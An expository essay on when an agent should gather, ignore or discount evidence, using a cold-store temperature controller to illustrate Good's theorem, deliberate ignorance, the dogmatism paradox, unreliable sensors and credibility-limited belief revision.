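The probability that the store is warm at noon is about 0.56, so the controller should start the cooling. If it had assumed that the temperature could not change, the two readings would have cancelled out, the probability would have been 0.2, and the cooling would have stayed off. The controller does not have to decide in advance whether to revise or update. If the store is warm, a recent change is 3.6 times as probable as a fault that lasted all morning, so the controller should have somebody check the door before it recalls any food.

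This calculation allows for thermometer errors, whereas Friedman and Halpern's main model assumes that every observation is true. They also describe their agent as "passive", meaning that it observes the world without influencing it, so its choices do not affect what it observes.

### When the evidence never comes

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence is likely enough to arrive. Suppose the second thermometer will report with probability a, and the controller will start the cooling after the delay if it receives no report. Waiting then beats cooling at once only if a is greater than d/5. If d is 2, for example, the controller should wait only if it estimates the chance of a report to be above 40%. It also needs a deadline, because a broken thermometer could otherwise keep it waiting until all the food spoiled.

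A worse problem arises when the agent can get evidence only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, whereas the forest example assumed that information would arrive anyway. Fisher and Hanemann think that information about environmental costs usually comes from separate research, so development is often unnecessary for learning about them. The cold store's new backup unit is a case of dependent learning, because the controller has to switch the unit on to find out whether it works, and would never use it if it waited for proof first.

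*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) reports a simulation of this problem. Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code, and the forum contributor dan.pandori reproduced the results. The essay responds to the writer Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that people understand the long-run consequences of their actions too poorly to say which action is better for everyone affected.

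In the simulation, an agent chooses one of ten interventions or a safe option at each of 500 steps. Each intervention has a fixed value per step, drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half are harmful. The safe option is worth zero. An agent that chooses an intervention receives a noisy signal of that intervention's value but learns nothing about the others.

One agent has precise starting beliefs. Two others formally suspend judgement by using a range of starting beliefs in which the average value of each intervention could be anything from −1.5 to 1.5. They update that range in the same way but follow different rules when it does not determine which option is better. A fourth agent ignores what it learns.

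| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value over 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Samples a value for each intervention from its beliefs and takes the highest, if it beats zero | About 661 |
| Free-picker | Picks at random among options that are not clearly worse than another | About 670 |
| Random | Picks any intervention at random | Near 0 |
| Defaulter | Takes the safe option unless an intervention looks better than zero even on its most pessimistic estimate | Exactly 0 |

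The difference between the top two agents is too small to mean anything. An agent that knew the best intervention from the start would average about 770, so both did well. The free-picker began with eleven options it could not rule out, averaged fewer than two by step 100, and ended with one. The defaulter never tried an intervention in any run. Its most pessimistic estimate of each was −1.5 at the start, and only trying an intervention could have changed its estimate.

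The defaulter's result follows from the rules, so repeating the simulation 300 times adds no evidence for it. The comparison with the free-picker is more informative because the two agents begin with identical beliefs, so the difference in their results comes from treating uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

The simulation also makes learning easy because the interventions' values never change, the signals are about exactly what matters, and a harmful choice causes a loss for only one step. If the safe option also produced evidence about the interventions, as leaving the cooling off does when the controller has a thermometer, the defaulter could learn from it and stop defaulting. In a separate simulation with one decision and no feedback, dan.pandori found that acting on an arbitrary best guess did no better than flipping a coin.

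DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended defaulting to inaction. He claims that impartial concern for others gives no reason to favour any option, including inaction, so people are free to choose for other reasons. The defaulter's policy is therefore one possible response to his argument, but he does not endorse it.

DiGiovanni also objected to the essay's model of exploration, because nobody knows how much time they will have to use what they learn. In the model, an agent can stay in a familiar area worth 1 per step or try an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar area is worth 2 per step if it is favourable. If it is harmful, the agent loses 50 once and goes back. Over T steps, trying it is better on average if the chance that it is favourable is above 51/(T + 51), which is about 0.84 for 10 steps and 0.09 for 500. An agent that can say only that the chance is between 0.15 and 0.9 should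 therefore explore if it has 500 steps. If it might have only 10, its beliefs do not settle whether to explore, because 0.84 falls within that range.

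## Deliberate ignorance and the case for refusing free evidence

A deliberately ignorant controller chooses to do without evidence it could easily have, whereas a controller that waits still intends to use any evidence that arrives. Good's theorem shows that, under several assumptions, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Philosophers and economists have found reasons to refuse free evidence by dropping these assumptions.

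### Not seeking, not using and disbelieving

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel define deliberate ignorance as a conscious decision, by a person or a group, not to seek information or not to use it. They focus mainly on cases where the information would be easy to get and could bring large benefits. Kornhauser, in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, points out that "ignorance" can mean either lacking knowledge or disregarding it, and that disregard can be weak or strong. In weak disregard, people pay no attention to something they know, so they would act the same way whatever its content. In strong disregard, they assume that something they know is false, as a physicist does when ignoring friction to work out how fast a ball rolls down a slope.

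| Form of ignorance | What the controller does | Probability of "warm" it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeking | Leaves the thermometer unread | 0.2 |
| Not using (weak disregard) | Reads "warm" and acts as if it had not | 0.2 |
| Disbelieving (strong disregard) | Reads "warm" and acts as if the store were certainly cold | 0 |

The physicist still believes friction exists, and leaving it out does no harm if the resulting error is small. Storing the 0 as a belief in a controller would be a serious mistake, because conditionalisation can never raise a probability of zero.

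Not seeking evidence and not using it lead to the same action here, but people find not using it much harder. Courts tell juries to disregard inadmissible testimony they have already heard, yet Kornhauser notes evidence that consciously trying to ignore something does not fully remove its effects. This is a reason for drug trials to keep doctors and patients from knowing who received which treatment, instead of asking them to forget it.

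Deliberate ignorance differs from rational ignorance, which means declining information because it costs more than it is worth. A controller that refuses to pay 15 for a reading worth 10.2 is rationally ignorant, and Good's theorem gives it no reason to pay. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues set this case aside as boring in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*.

Nobody chooses inattention, unlike deliberate ignorance. Kornhauser imagines a student who fills her timetable with psychology, economics and political science, and asks whether she has chosen to be ignorant of physics. It seems best to say she chose ignorance only if she considered physics and turned it down. Requiring her to have reasoned carefully about it would be too strict. Kornhauser thinks very few cases would then count as deliberate ignorance, and those few would probably be rational.

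Self-deception changes what a person believes as well as what evidence she has. Someone with one parent who carries the mutation for Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of carrying it too. Trimmer and colleagues contrast two kinds of model. In the first, a person who declines the test must still believe her chance is 50%. In the second, she can choose to believe it is anything from 0% to 100%, and only this kind involves self-deception. Epistemic rationality, which concerns what to believe given one's evidence, does not require her to take the test, but it does require her to believe her chance is 50% if she declines. Whether she should take it is mainly a matter of practical rationality, which concerns what to do given one's aims.

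### What ignorance can buy

In *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*, Brown and Walasek sort the published models by whether a person gains more pleasant beliefs, greater consistency or better decisions from choosing ignorance.

In models of the first type, people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them. In a 2003 model by the economist Botond Kőszegi, a patient weighs how much a diagnosis would help her choose treatment against the distress of bad news. Suppose she has an even chance of being ill, good news would bring relief worth 10, and bad news would cause distress worth 30. A test with no medical use would leave her 10 worse off on average. If she would also gain 50 from earlier treatment when ill, the test would leave her 15 better off on average, and she should take it.

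This does not contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that evidence affects payoffs only through decisions. The test is not free evidence in this sense, because it also affects her payoffs directly, through her feelings. The example also assumes that bad news hurts more than good news helps. If her distress rose in proportion to the probability of illness, the two effects would cancel out on average, and she would have no emotional reason to avoid the test.

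Russell Golman and George Loewenstein developed a model in which distress also depends on how much attention people pay to a belief. Trimmer and colleagues apply it to HIV testing. A person weighs the value of treatment and of satisfying her curiosity against the unpleasantness of thinking more about being infected. She may therefore avoid a test while she rarely thinks about whether she is infected, but take it once something makes the question hard to ignore, because she is then already thinking about it.

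Brown and Walasek add that many models leave out the difference between receiving bad news and living with it. Someone may vividly imagine hearing a diagnosis in the doctor's surgery and give less thought to how she will feel once she has adapted. She may then be refusing the test because she has misjudged her own future feelings. These models usually take people's preferences as given, so they can explain why someone avoids a test without showing that she is right to avoid it.

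In the second type of model, people dislike beliefs that conflict with each other or with their image of themselves, or they find it hard to change their minds. These are weak epistemic reasons for refusing evidence, because a consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false.

In the third type, ignoring information leads to better decisions. A forecaster may discard data to avoid overfitting, which means fitting her model to accidental patterns. Or she may use take-the-best, a rule by which she compares two options on the most important feature and considers the next feature only if they tie. An ideal agent would need neither, since it could give every piece of data the right weight, including none. The benefit therefore depends on a limit or flaw in how the agent processes information.

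### The dogmatism argument

A person might also refuse evidence because she already knows the answer. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument for this in a 1972 lecture in Cambridge, according to *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, and Gilbert Harman published a version the next year. Let p be any claim, such as "the store is cold".

1. I know that p is true.
2. Any evidence against a true claim is misleading.
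3. So I know that any evidence against p is misleading.
4. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
5. So I should disregard any evidence against p that I meet in future.

The premises look reasonable, but the conclusion would allow an owner who knows that her store is cold to tape over the thermometer. Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. *The Kripke-Harman Dogmatism Paradox* (2011) explains his reply by separating two times. Before the thermometer reads "warm", the owner knows that the store is cold, so she also knows that a "warm" reading would be misleading. Once she sees that reading, her total evidence may no longer support either claim, and she cannot use step 3 to dismiss the reading.

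The reply works against someone who has already seen the evidence, but Kripke was concerned with a resolution made in advance. While the owner still knows that the store is cold, she may decide never to look at the thermometer, since a "warm" reading could only mislead her. Harman's point that she would lose her knowledge by looking might even seem to support that decision.

Some later philosophers have defended step 4 by comparing misleading evidence to the testimony of a known liar. They conclude that anyone who accepts this step may also have to accept some dogmatism. *What do you do with misleading evidence?* (2004) rejects the step, arguing that people may not disregard evidence even when they know it is misleading. *Knowledge And Dogmatism* (2013) considers a sceptical version of the puzzle, which concludes that nobody knows anything, because knowledge would permit people to ignore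 contrary evidence and nobody may ever ignore it. The article answers that knowledge never permits people to ignore evidence.

Much depends on how certain a person must be to know something. If the owner gives "cold" a probability of 1 and conditionalises, no reading can change her mind, so she has no need to avoid the thermometer. If knowledge requires less than certainty, Good's theorem gives her a reason to look. Contrary evidence can be worth having even if it is more likely than not to be misleading. Suppose the controller gives "warm" a probability of 0.01, which many people would count as knowing that the store is cold, and can have two free, independent readings. Both will be "warm" about 18 times in a thousand, and the store will be cold on about ten of those occasions. Even so, cooling the store after two "warm" readings reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0.73.

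An owner who is certain that the store is cold could still have a reason not to look if she feared that a "warm" reading would shake her confidence more than it should. That reason would come from doubt about how she will respond to evidence and would have little to do with knowing that the store is cold.

### Doubt about one's own response

Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalise. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody should be certain of this. A stroke or a drug could interfere, and anyone who has read about common errors in reasoning has some evidence that they make those errors too. Even an agent that always conditionalises can reasonably doubt that it will do so next time.

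In Neth's main example, Ann can make a small bet, a large bet or no bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The small bet wins or loses 1, and the large bet wins 2 or loses 10. She now thinks that if the first toss lands heads, the second has a two-thirds chance of landing heads too, and likewise for tails. If she watches the first toss and conditionalises, she will make a small bet worth 1/3 on average. But she may overreact and become 95% confident, in which case she would make a large bet, worth −2 on average by her present probabilities. (Neth uses 90%, at which the two bets would look equally good to her.)

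If ε is her probability of overreacting, watching the toss is worth:

(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

This is negative if ε is above 1/7, or about 14%. In that case, Ann should look away, even though watching is free and the toss is relevant to her bet.

If she doesn't watch, her forecast of the second toss has an expected squared error of 0.25. If she watches, the expected error is about 0.22 when she conditionalises and 0.30 when she overreacts, so she should expect watching to make her forecast more accurate as long as ε is below about 35%. If ε is between 14% and 35%, she has an epistemic reason to watch and a practical reason not to. Above 35%, she has both kinds of reason not to watch.

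Neth thinks doubts like Ann's explain some ordinary behaviour. Teachers mark essays without seeing students' names because they might otherwise give too much weight to earlier grades. Investors may do better not to check their shares every day, in case small changes tempt them to trade. Someone may avoid a social media feed even if everything on it is true, because companies chose the items to influence her.

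Neth also proves that any agent with some chance of not conditionalising faces at least one possible decision in which it should refuse free information. The proof assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to which option is best. Because the result only guarantees that such a decision exists, a small doubt about conditionalising need not justify ignorance in the decision at hand.

The cold store shows how large the doubt may need to be. Suppose the controller knows that it would discard the stock after any "warm" reading, which loses 80. A "warm" reading has a probability of 0.26, and there is a further 0.02 chance that the store is warm but the thermometer reads "cold", in which case the controller does nothing and loses 100. Its expected loss with the reading is:

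0.26 × 80 + 0.02 × 100 = 22.8

| What the controller does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Takes the reading and cools the store if it is "warm" | 9.8 |
| Takes no reading and leaves the store alone | 20 |
| Takes the reading and discards the stock if it is "warm" | 22.8 |

The controller should refuse the reading if it cannot change its response. But if discarding the stock lost less than about 69, taking the reading would be better than refusing it, even with the overreaction. If the controller overreacts only some of the time and otherwise starts the cooling, it should refuse the reading only if its chance of overreacting is above about 78%.

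This controller's fault may lie in how it acts on its beliefs. It may correctly raise the probability of "warm" to 0.69 and then discard the stock, even though cooling would save it for 30. The reading still makes the controller's forecast more accurate, so the controller has an epistemic reason to take it. But its job is to protect the food, so it should refuse the reading.

A better solution, where possible, is to prevent the bad response to the evidence. Disabling the controller's ability to discard stock would be worth up to 10.2, the difference between 20 and 9.8. Kornhauser recalls that Circe offered Odysseus two ways to sail safely past the Sirens, whose song would otherwise make him steer onto the rocks. He could fill his ears with wax or be tied to the mast. Both would save his ship, but only the mast would let him hear the song. Ignorance, like the wax, is second best for an agent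 that expects to respond badly, and it is rational when the agent has no worthwhile way to control its later choices.

### Evidence that the agent cannot identify

The theorem also assumes that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence is true in each case. Pettigrew describes a game in which this assumption fails. Someone has a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. He will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The listener can then accept a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise.

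Before hearing the answer, she should decline the gamble, because it loses 1/3 on average. After either answer, she rules out one colour and gives teal a probability of one half, so the gamble looks worth 0.5 and she accepts it. She can foresee that she will accept the gamble whichever answer she hears, so by her present standards she should refuse to listen.

The listener can avoid this by taking into account how the speaker chooses his words. If she knows his rule, she can infer from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief is ochre, and she declines the gamble. She accepts it only after "rose or teal", so listening is worth 1/3 on average.

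Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that perception can create a similar problem that is harder to escape. He assumes that people's evidence can include facts about the world, such as that a wall is red, as well as facts about how things look to them. In his main example, a woman is 99% sure that a wall is red and made of sandalwood. She gives a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. She knows that the two tricks cannot happen together.

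| What the wall is | What she learns | Her confidence in red sandalwood |
|---|---|---|
| Red sandalwood | It is red and made of sandalwood | 100% |
| White sandalwood under red light | It is made of sandalwood | About 99.5% |
| Red ordinary wood with perfume | It is red | About 99.5% |

Everything she learns is true, but her confidence will rise whatever the wall is like. Suppose she can choose between a ticket that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a certain payment of 0.9925. She currently values the ticket at 0.99, so she prefers the certain payment. After examining the wall, she would always choose the ticket. By her current estimate, examining the wall first would lower her expected payoff by 0.0025, so she should choose before examining it.

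The philosopher Kevin Dorst replies that evidence cannot have this structure. He proposes that if two possible bodies of evidence are compatible, one must contain all the information in the other, which rules out the sandalwood case. Das objects that sight and smell are separate senses, and that a fault in one should not stop a person from learning through the other.

Another reply is that evidence consists only of appearances. The wall looks red and smells of sandalwood in all three cases, so the woman learns nothing and stays at 99%. Das points out that people can misjudge even their own sensations. For example, someone who expects hot water may briefly mistake icy water for hot. He also argues that people who rely only on appearances need some prior reason to think appearances usually match the world, and it is unclear what that reason could be.

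The solution to the handkerchief game does not work well here either. If the woman took account of exactly which evidence she had received, she would have to conclude under the red light that the wall was white. But the wall looks red to her, and she cannot tell that her eyes have failed to give her evidence.

The reply from appearances is much more convincing for the cold store. The controller can record its evidence as "the thermometer reads 'warm'", and it has the thermometer's error rate. The problem returns if a programmer makes it record "the store is warm" as a fact. Suppose cooling carried a loss of 75. A controller that used the error rate would give a probability of 0.69 that the store is warm after a "warm" reading and leave the store alone, with an expected loss of 20 overall. A controller that treated every reading as a fact would start the cooling and have an expected loss of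 21.5. This second controller would do better without the thermometer, but the obvious remedy is to correct what it records.

### Caution about risk and ambiguity

Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility, and many people's choices do not do this. The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in 1953. Someone holding one of a hundred lottery tickets faces two separate choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D.

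| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| B | £1m | £0 | £5m |
| C | £0 | £1m | £1m |
| D | £0 | £0 | £5m |

Many people prefer A to B because A guarantees £1m, but prefer D to C because neither guarantees anything. No assignment of utilities makes both preferences maximise expected utility. Pettigrew shows that these people must also refuse free evidence in one of the two choices. Suppose they could first learn whether their ticket is above 89. If it is 89 or below, the two options in each pair pay the same. If it is above 89, each pair offers a choice between £1m for certain and a ten in eleven chance of £5m. Whichever they prefer conflicts with one of their original preferences.

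The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, allows both preferences. It starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, the function might be the square of the chance. If £1m has a utility of 1 and £5m a utility of 2, option A is worth 1 and B is worth:

0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901

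She therefore chooses A. But if she learned that her ticket was above 89, the chance of £5m would be worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and she would take it over a certain £1m. Looking first would give her the same outcomes as B, so she prefers not to look.

Another kind of caution is avoiding bets whose probabilities are unknown. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People who can win £1m by betting on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow" tend to choose "black or yellow". That bet has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning, while the chance for "red or yellow" could be anything from one-third to one.

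One rule that fits this choice uses a range of probabilities and picks the option with the best worst case. Suppose someone following this rule could learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing a bet. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the chance of red is at least one-third, but the chance of black might be zero, so she would choose "red or yellow". Learning first would therefore reduce her guaranteed chance of winning from two-thirds to one-third, so she should refuse to learn.

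Agents with imprecise probabilities do not always refuse evidence. If the controller could only place the probability of "warm" between 0.1 and 0.4, the same rule would make it start the cooling at once and lose 30. With a reading, it would start the cooling only after "warm", and its expected loss would be at most 16.6.

Critics often object to these theories because they can lead agents to refuse free evidence. According to Neth, Buchak considers this a serious drawback of her own theory. Neth also quotes Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, who asked in 2008 which theories never require or permit people to pay to avoid free data. They knew of only one, Bayesian decision theory with a single, well-behaved set of starting probabilities, which excludes imprecise ones. Neth replies that even this theory can recommend ignorance to an agent such as Ann, who doubts that she will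 conditionalise, so its supporters should be careful about using the objection.

That reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. Ann refuses evidence because she expects to make a mistake, while Buchak's agent refuses it even though she expects to follow her own theory perfectly. Neither would lose anything by looking if she could commit beforehand to the option she now prefers. Both also refuse for practical reasons. The lottery player would have more accurate beliefs about her ticket if she looked.

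### When other people react

Committing to a choice does not help when the problem is how others will respond to what someone knows. Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, give the example of a government agency that wants internet service but does not know which of two technical solutions it needs. The agency offers bidders a report from which they could work out the right one. A small company can invest in one of the solutions before bidding, which lets it bid low. Its only rival, a large company, will not invest and chooses between a high bid and a low one.

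If both companies read the report, the small one invests in the right solution. The large one then bids low to compete, and the small company's payoff is 1. If the small company publicly refuses to read the report, investing becomes too risky for it, so it bids high. The large company can then safely bid high too, and the small company's payoff is 2.

| What the small company does | Rival's bid | Small company's payoff |
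|---|---|---|
| Reads the report openly | Low | 1 |
| Publicly refuses to read it | High | 2 |
| Reads it secretly while its rival believes that it refused | High | 3 |

The last row shows that the information is still valuable to the small company, which gains from refusing it only because its rival believes the company is ignorant. The refusal must therefore be visible and irreversible. For example, the company might submit its bid before the agency releases the report. A promise not to read the report would not be credible, because the company would do better to break it in secret.

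The agency loses from this, since it gets neither low bids nor the solution it needs. Taneva and Wiseman conclude that anyone who provides information to competing parties must make sure the parties are willing to look at it. They also show that the option of refusing information can leave all the parties worse off, even when the provider is trying to help them.

People who sell information can exploit these reactions. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (Milchtaich, 2026) describes a seller who gives some information away to make a buyer pay more for the rest. In one example, a judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, and a prosecutor cares only about getting a conviction. The probability is now 80%, so the prosecutor would pay nothing for further investigation.

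The seller then gives the judge the result of a free test. The test always comes out "innocent" if the defendant is innocent, and does so slightly less than a quarter of the time if the defendant is guilty. An "innocent" result has about a 40% chance of occurring, and would lower the probability of guilt to just under 50% and lead to an acquittal. The prosecutor would then pay almost the full value of a conviction for a second test that was very likely to bring the probability back up to 50%. If a conviction is worth 1, the seller can expect to earn nearly 0.4.

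Milchtaich proves that the seller's gain from giving information away never exceeds the buyer's direct loss from receiving it. In another example, two investors each choose between two firms, only one of which will succeed. Backing the successful firm earns 1, which they share if they both chose it. When the firms look equally good, the investors choose at random and earn 0.75 between them on average, so they would pay up to 0.25 to learn which firm will succeed. If a free hint makes one firm two-thirds likely to succeed, they both choose that firm. Their expected total then falls to about 0.67, and the most they would pay for the answer rises to about 0.33.

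Buyers would like to refuse such gifts, but the prosecutor gains nothing by not looking at the result, because the judge will still see it. A judge who wants to reach the right verdict has no reason to refuse the information. Milchtaich shows that the scheme cannot work on someone who only uses the information to make their own decision, which agrees with Good's theorem.

That result assumes the buyer responds well to what it learns. In one variation, the seller threatens to release harmful information unless the buyer pays, and earns at least as much as it would by giving the information away. The overreacting controller would be vulnerable to this threat even though it has no rivals, since it would be better off paying up to 2.8 to avoid a free thermometer reading.

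## Evidence from unreliable sources

An agent with a faulty thermometer can discount the reading rather than believe it or refuse to look at it. Discounting uses the evidence, because the agent combines the reading with what it knows about the thermometer. A deliberately ignorant controller, by contrast, keeps its probability for "warm" at 0.2 however good its thermometer is.

### Likelihood ratios

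How much weight a report deserves depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(report, given that the claim is true) / P(report, given that the claim is false)

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The figures below are for a controller that starts with odds of 1 to 4 on "warm".

| How often the thermometer is right | Likelihood ratio of a "warm" reading | Probability of "warm" after a "warm" reading | After a "cold" reading |
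|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

A thermometer that is right half the time does no better than a coin toss, so its readings leave the controller's belief unchanged. One that is right 10% of the time, perhaps because someone wired it backwards, is as useful as one that is right 90% of the time, provided the controller knows about the fault.

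Sources this consistently wrong are rare. Someone who knows nothing about the store will be right about half the time when choosing between "warm" and "cold", and would need good information to be wrong nine times out of ten. If the same person had to guess the temperature to the nearest degree, nearly every guess would be wrong, but each wrong guess would rule out only one temperature. A long record of mistakes is therefore not enough reason to believe the opposite of what a source reports.

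A good record can be misleading too. A thermometer stuck on "cold" is right on 80% of inspections in this store, but its reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 because the thermometer would also read "cold" in a warm store.

### A thermometer that may not work

Suppose the thermometer works with probability q. A working thermometer is right 90% of the time, while a broken one reads "warm" or "cold" at random.

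P("warm" reading, given warm) = 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

P("warm" reading, given cold) = 0.1q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.4q

The controller should start the cooling if the probability of "warm" is above 0.3, which is odds of 3 to 7. The starting odds are 1 to 4, so the likelihood ratio must be above 12/7, which requires q to be above about 0.33.

| q | Probability of "warm" after a "warm" reading | Best action | Value of having the reading |
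|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | Cool | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | Cool | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | Leave alone | 0 |
| 0 | 0.20 | Leave alone | 0 |

When q is 0.5, the thermometer may well be broken and the store is probably cold, but the controller should still act on a "warm" reading. When q is below 0.33, the controller should leave the store alone whatever the thermometer reads, so it can ignore the reading for this decision.

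The reading still shifts the controller's belief, which can affect a later decision. Suppose q is 0.25 and a second thermometer of the same quality, which fails independently of the first, also reads "warm". Together the two readings raise the probability of "warm" to 0.36, which is enough to justify cooling. A controller that had discarded each reading as too weak would still put the probability at 0.2.

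Dropping reports is more attractive when examining them takes time and attention. *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers* (Ball, Bono and colleagues, 2024) models someone who receives filtered messages, some of them malicious. She can accept them all unexamined, ignore them all, or examine them, which takes more effort the more she learns. Suppose she gains 1 by accepting a legitimate message, loses 1 by accepting a malicious one, and loses 1 for each unit of information she acquires (measured with natural logarithms). By the paper's formula, she should examine messages only if the chance that each is malicious is between about 0.27 and 0.73. Above 0.73, she should ignore them all. A better filter then doesn't help her until it brings the chance below 0.73.

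### Repeated readings from one probe

Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque note in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* that a robot may have to read a distance sensor several times before it can rely on the result. Repetition helps with errors that vary from one reading to the next, but much less with a lasting fault. If the probe is broken, the fault affects every reading, so the readings are not independent evidence about the store.

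The table shows the probability of "warm" when q is 0.5 and every reading so far has been "warm". Each reading from a working probe has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

| "Warm" readings | Separate probes, each with its own chance of being broken | One probe that gives random readings if broken | One probe that sticks on its first reading if broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
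| 2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 10 | Over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

If the probe might be stuck, the probability that the store is warm falls after the second reading, even though every reading is "warm". A working probe in a warm store occasionally reads "cold" by mistake, so it has only about a 35% chance of giving ten "warm" readings in a row, while a probe stuck on "warm" always does. A long run of "warm" readings is therefore mostly evidence that the probe is stuck, and after ten readings the probability that the store is warm is just below the level that justifies cooling. A controller that treated the ten readings as independent would be almost certain that the store was warm.

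### When a report lowers trust in its source

A reading is also evidence about whether the thermometer works. Given what the controller believes about the store, a working thermometer has a 26% chance of reading "warm", and a broken one has a 50% chance. If q, the probability that the thermometer works, starts at 0.5, a "warm" reading lowers it to 0.34, and a "cold" reading raises it to 0.60.

It is rational to trust a source less after a surprising report. People do this when a bathroom scale shows that they have gained 20 kilograms overnight. It may look circular for the controller to judge the thermometer by its expectation and its expectation by the thermometer, but it can avoid this by considering both questions together. After one "warm" reading, there are four possibilities:

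| | Thermometer works | Thermometer is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Store is warm | 24% | 13% |
| Store is cold | 11% | 53% |

The most likely explanation is that the store is cold and the thermometer is broken. But the two "warm" cases have a combined probability of 37%, so the controller should start the cooling and give the thermometer's readings less weight.

Agents with different expectations can reach opposite conclusions about the same source. A controller that started with a probability of 0.8 for "warm" would trust the thermometer more after a "warm" reading, while one that started out thinking "warm" was unlikely would trust it less, and neither would be making a mistake.

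If the agent takes its expectation for granted when it judges the source, it protects that expectation from contrary evidence. Suppose a second controller assumes that the store is cold whenever it assesses the thermometer, so it counts each "warm" reading as an error. It lowers its trust in the thermometer, then uses that lower trust to decide how much weight to give the reading. The table compares this controller with one that assesses the temperature and the thermometer's reliability together. In both cases, a broken thermometer gives a new random reading each time.

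| "Warm" readings | Considers both: thermometer works | Considers both: store is warm | Assumes cold: thermometer works | Assumes cold: store is warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.83 | Under 0.001 | 0.26 |

The controller that considers both questions loses some trust at first but regains it, because random readings would be unlikely to agree so often. The other controller never gets above about 0.26, however many "warm" readings it receives, so it never starts the cooling.

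An agent can avoid this by testing the source against something other than the disputed expectation. *How do I Know how much I don't Know?* (Pezzulo, Lorini and Calvi, 2004) describes artificial agents that get such a test in every round of a card game. An agent glimpses a red or blue card and can question witnesses before betting on the colour. It then sees the card properly and can revise how much it trusts its own perception and each witness. In the cold store, somebody could test the thermometer by putting it in ice water, whose temperature is known.

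### Rules for rejecting reports

Some programs store beliefs as a set of accepted sentences without probabilities. Such a program cannot respond to a report by raising its confidence from 0.2 to 0.27, so it needs a rule for when to accept a report. The standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, requires the agent to accept every new report and change its other beliefs as little as possible.

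Credibility-limited revision drops that requirement. The agent revises its beliefs if the report is credible and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Sauerwald (2024), in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces*, credits the idea to Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues, and sets out six conditions from a later version by Richard Booth and colleagues:

- The agent either accepts the report or keeps exactly the beliefs it had.
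- If the report is consistent with its beliefs, the agent adds it to them.
- The resulting beliefs are consistent.
- Reports that are logically equivalent have the same effect.
- If the agent would accept a report, it would also accept any weaker claim that follows from it.
- The agent responds to "A or B" as it would to A or as it would to B, or it keeps only the beliefs that those two responses share.

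The condition about consistent reports is risky when sources are unreliable. The rule protects existing beliefs from bad reports, but a controller with no opinion about whether the backup unit works would have to believe anyone who said it did.

An agent may also need an option between accepting a report and rejecting it entirely. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) adds one for moderately credible reports. The agent does not accept the report, but it stops believing the opposite. For example, a controller that believed its store was cold would have no belief either way after a moderately credible "warm" reading.

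An agent can also accept only part of a report. In *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, Aravanis and Koutras (2026) give the example of a robot told to fill a cup and put it on a table. The robot can do both if the cup is intact, but can only move the cup if it is broken. Earlier rules would have the agent reject the whole change in the broken-cup case or stop considering that case. Aravanis and Koutras let the agent accept only that the cup has moved. They call a change "credible" if it could happen from a given starting point, regardless of whether the person reporting it is honest.

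None of these rules determines which reports are credible, so a designer has to decide. The rules can also lose information that probabilities would keep. For example, if the controller rejects every report from thermometers with a q of 0.25, "warm" readings from two of them have no more effect than a reading from one.

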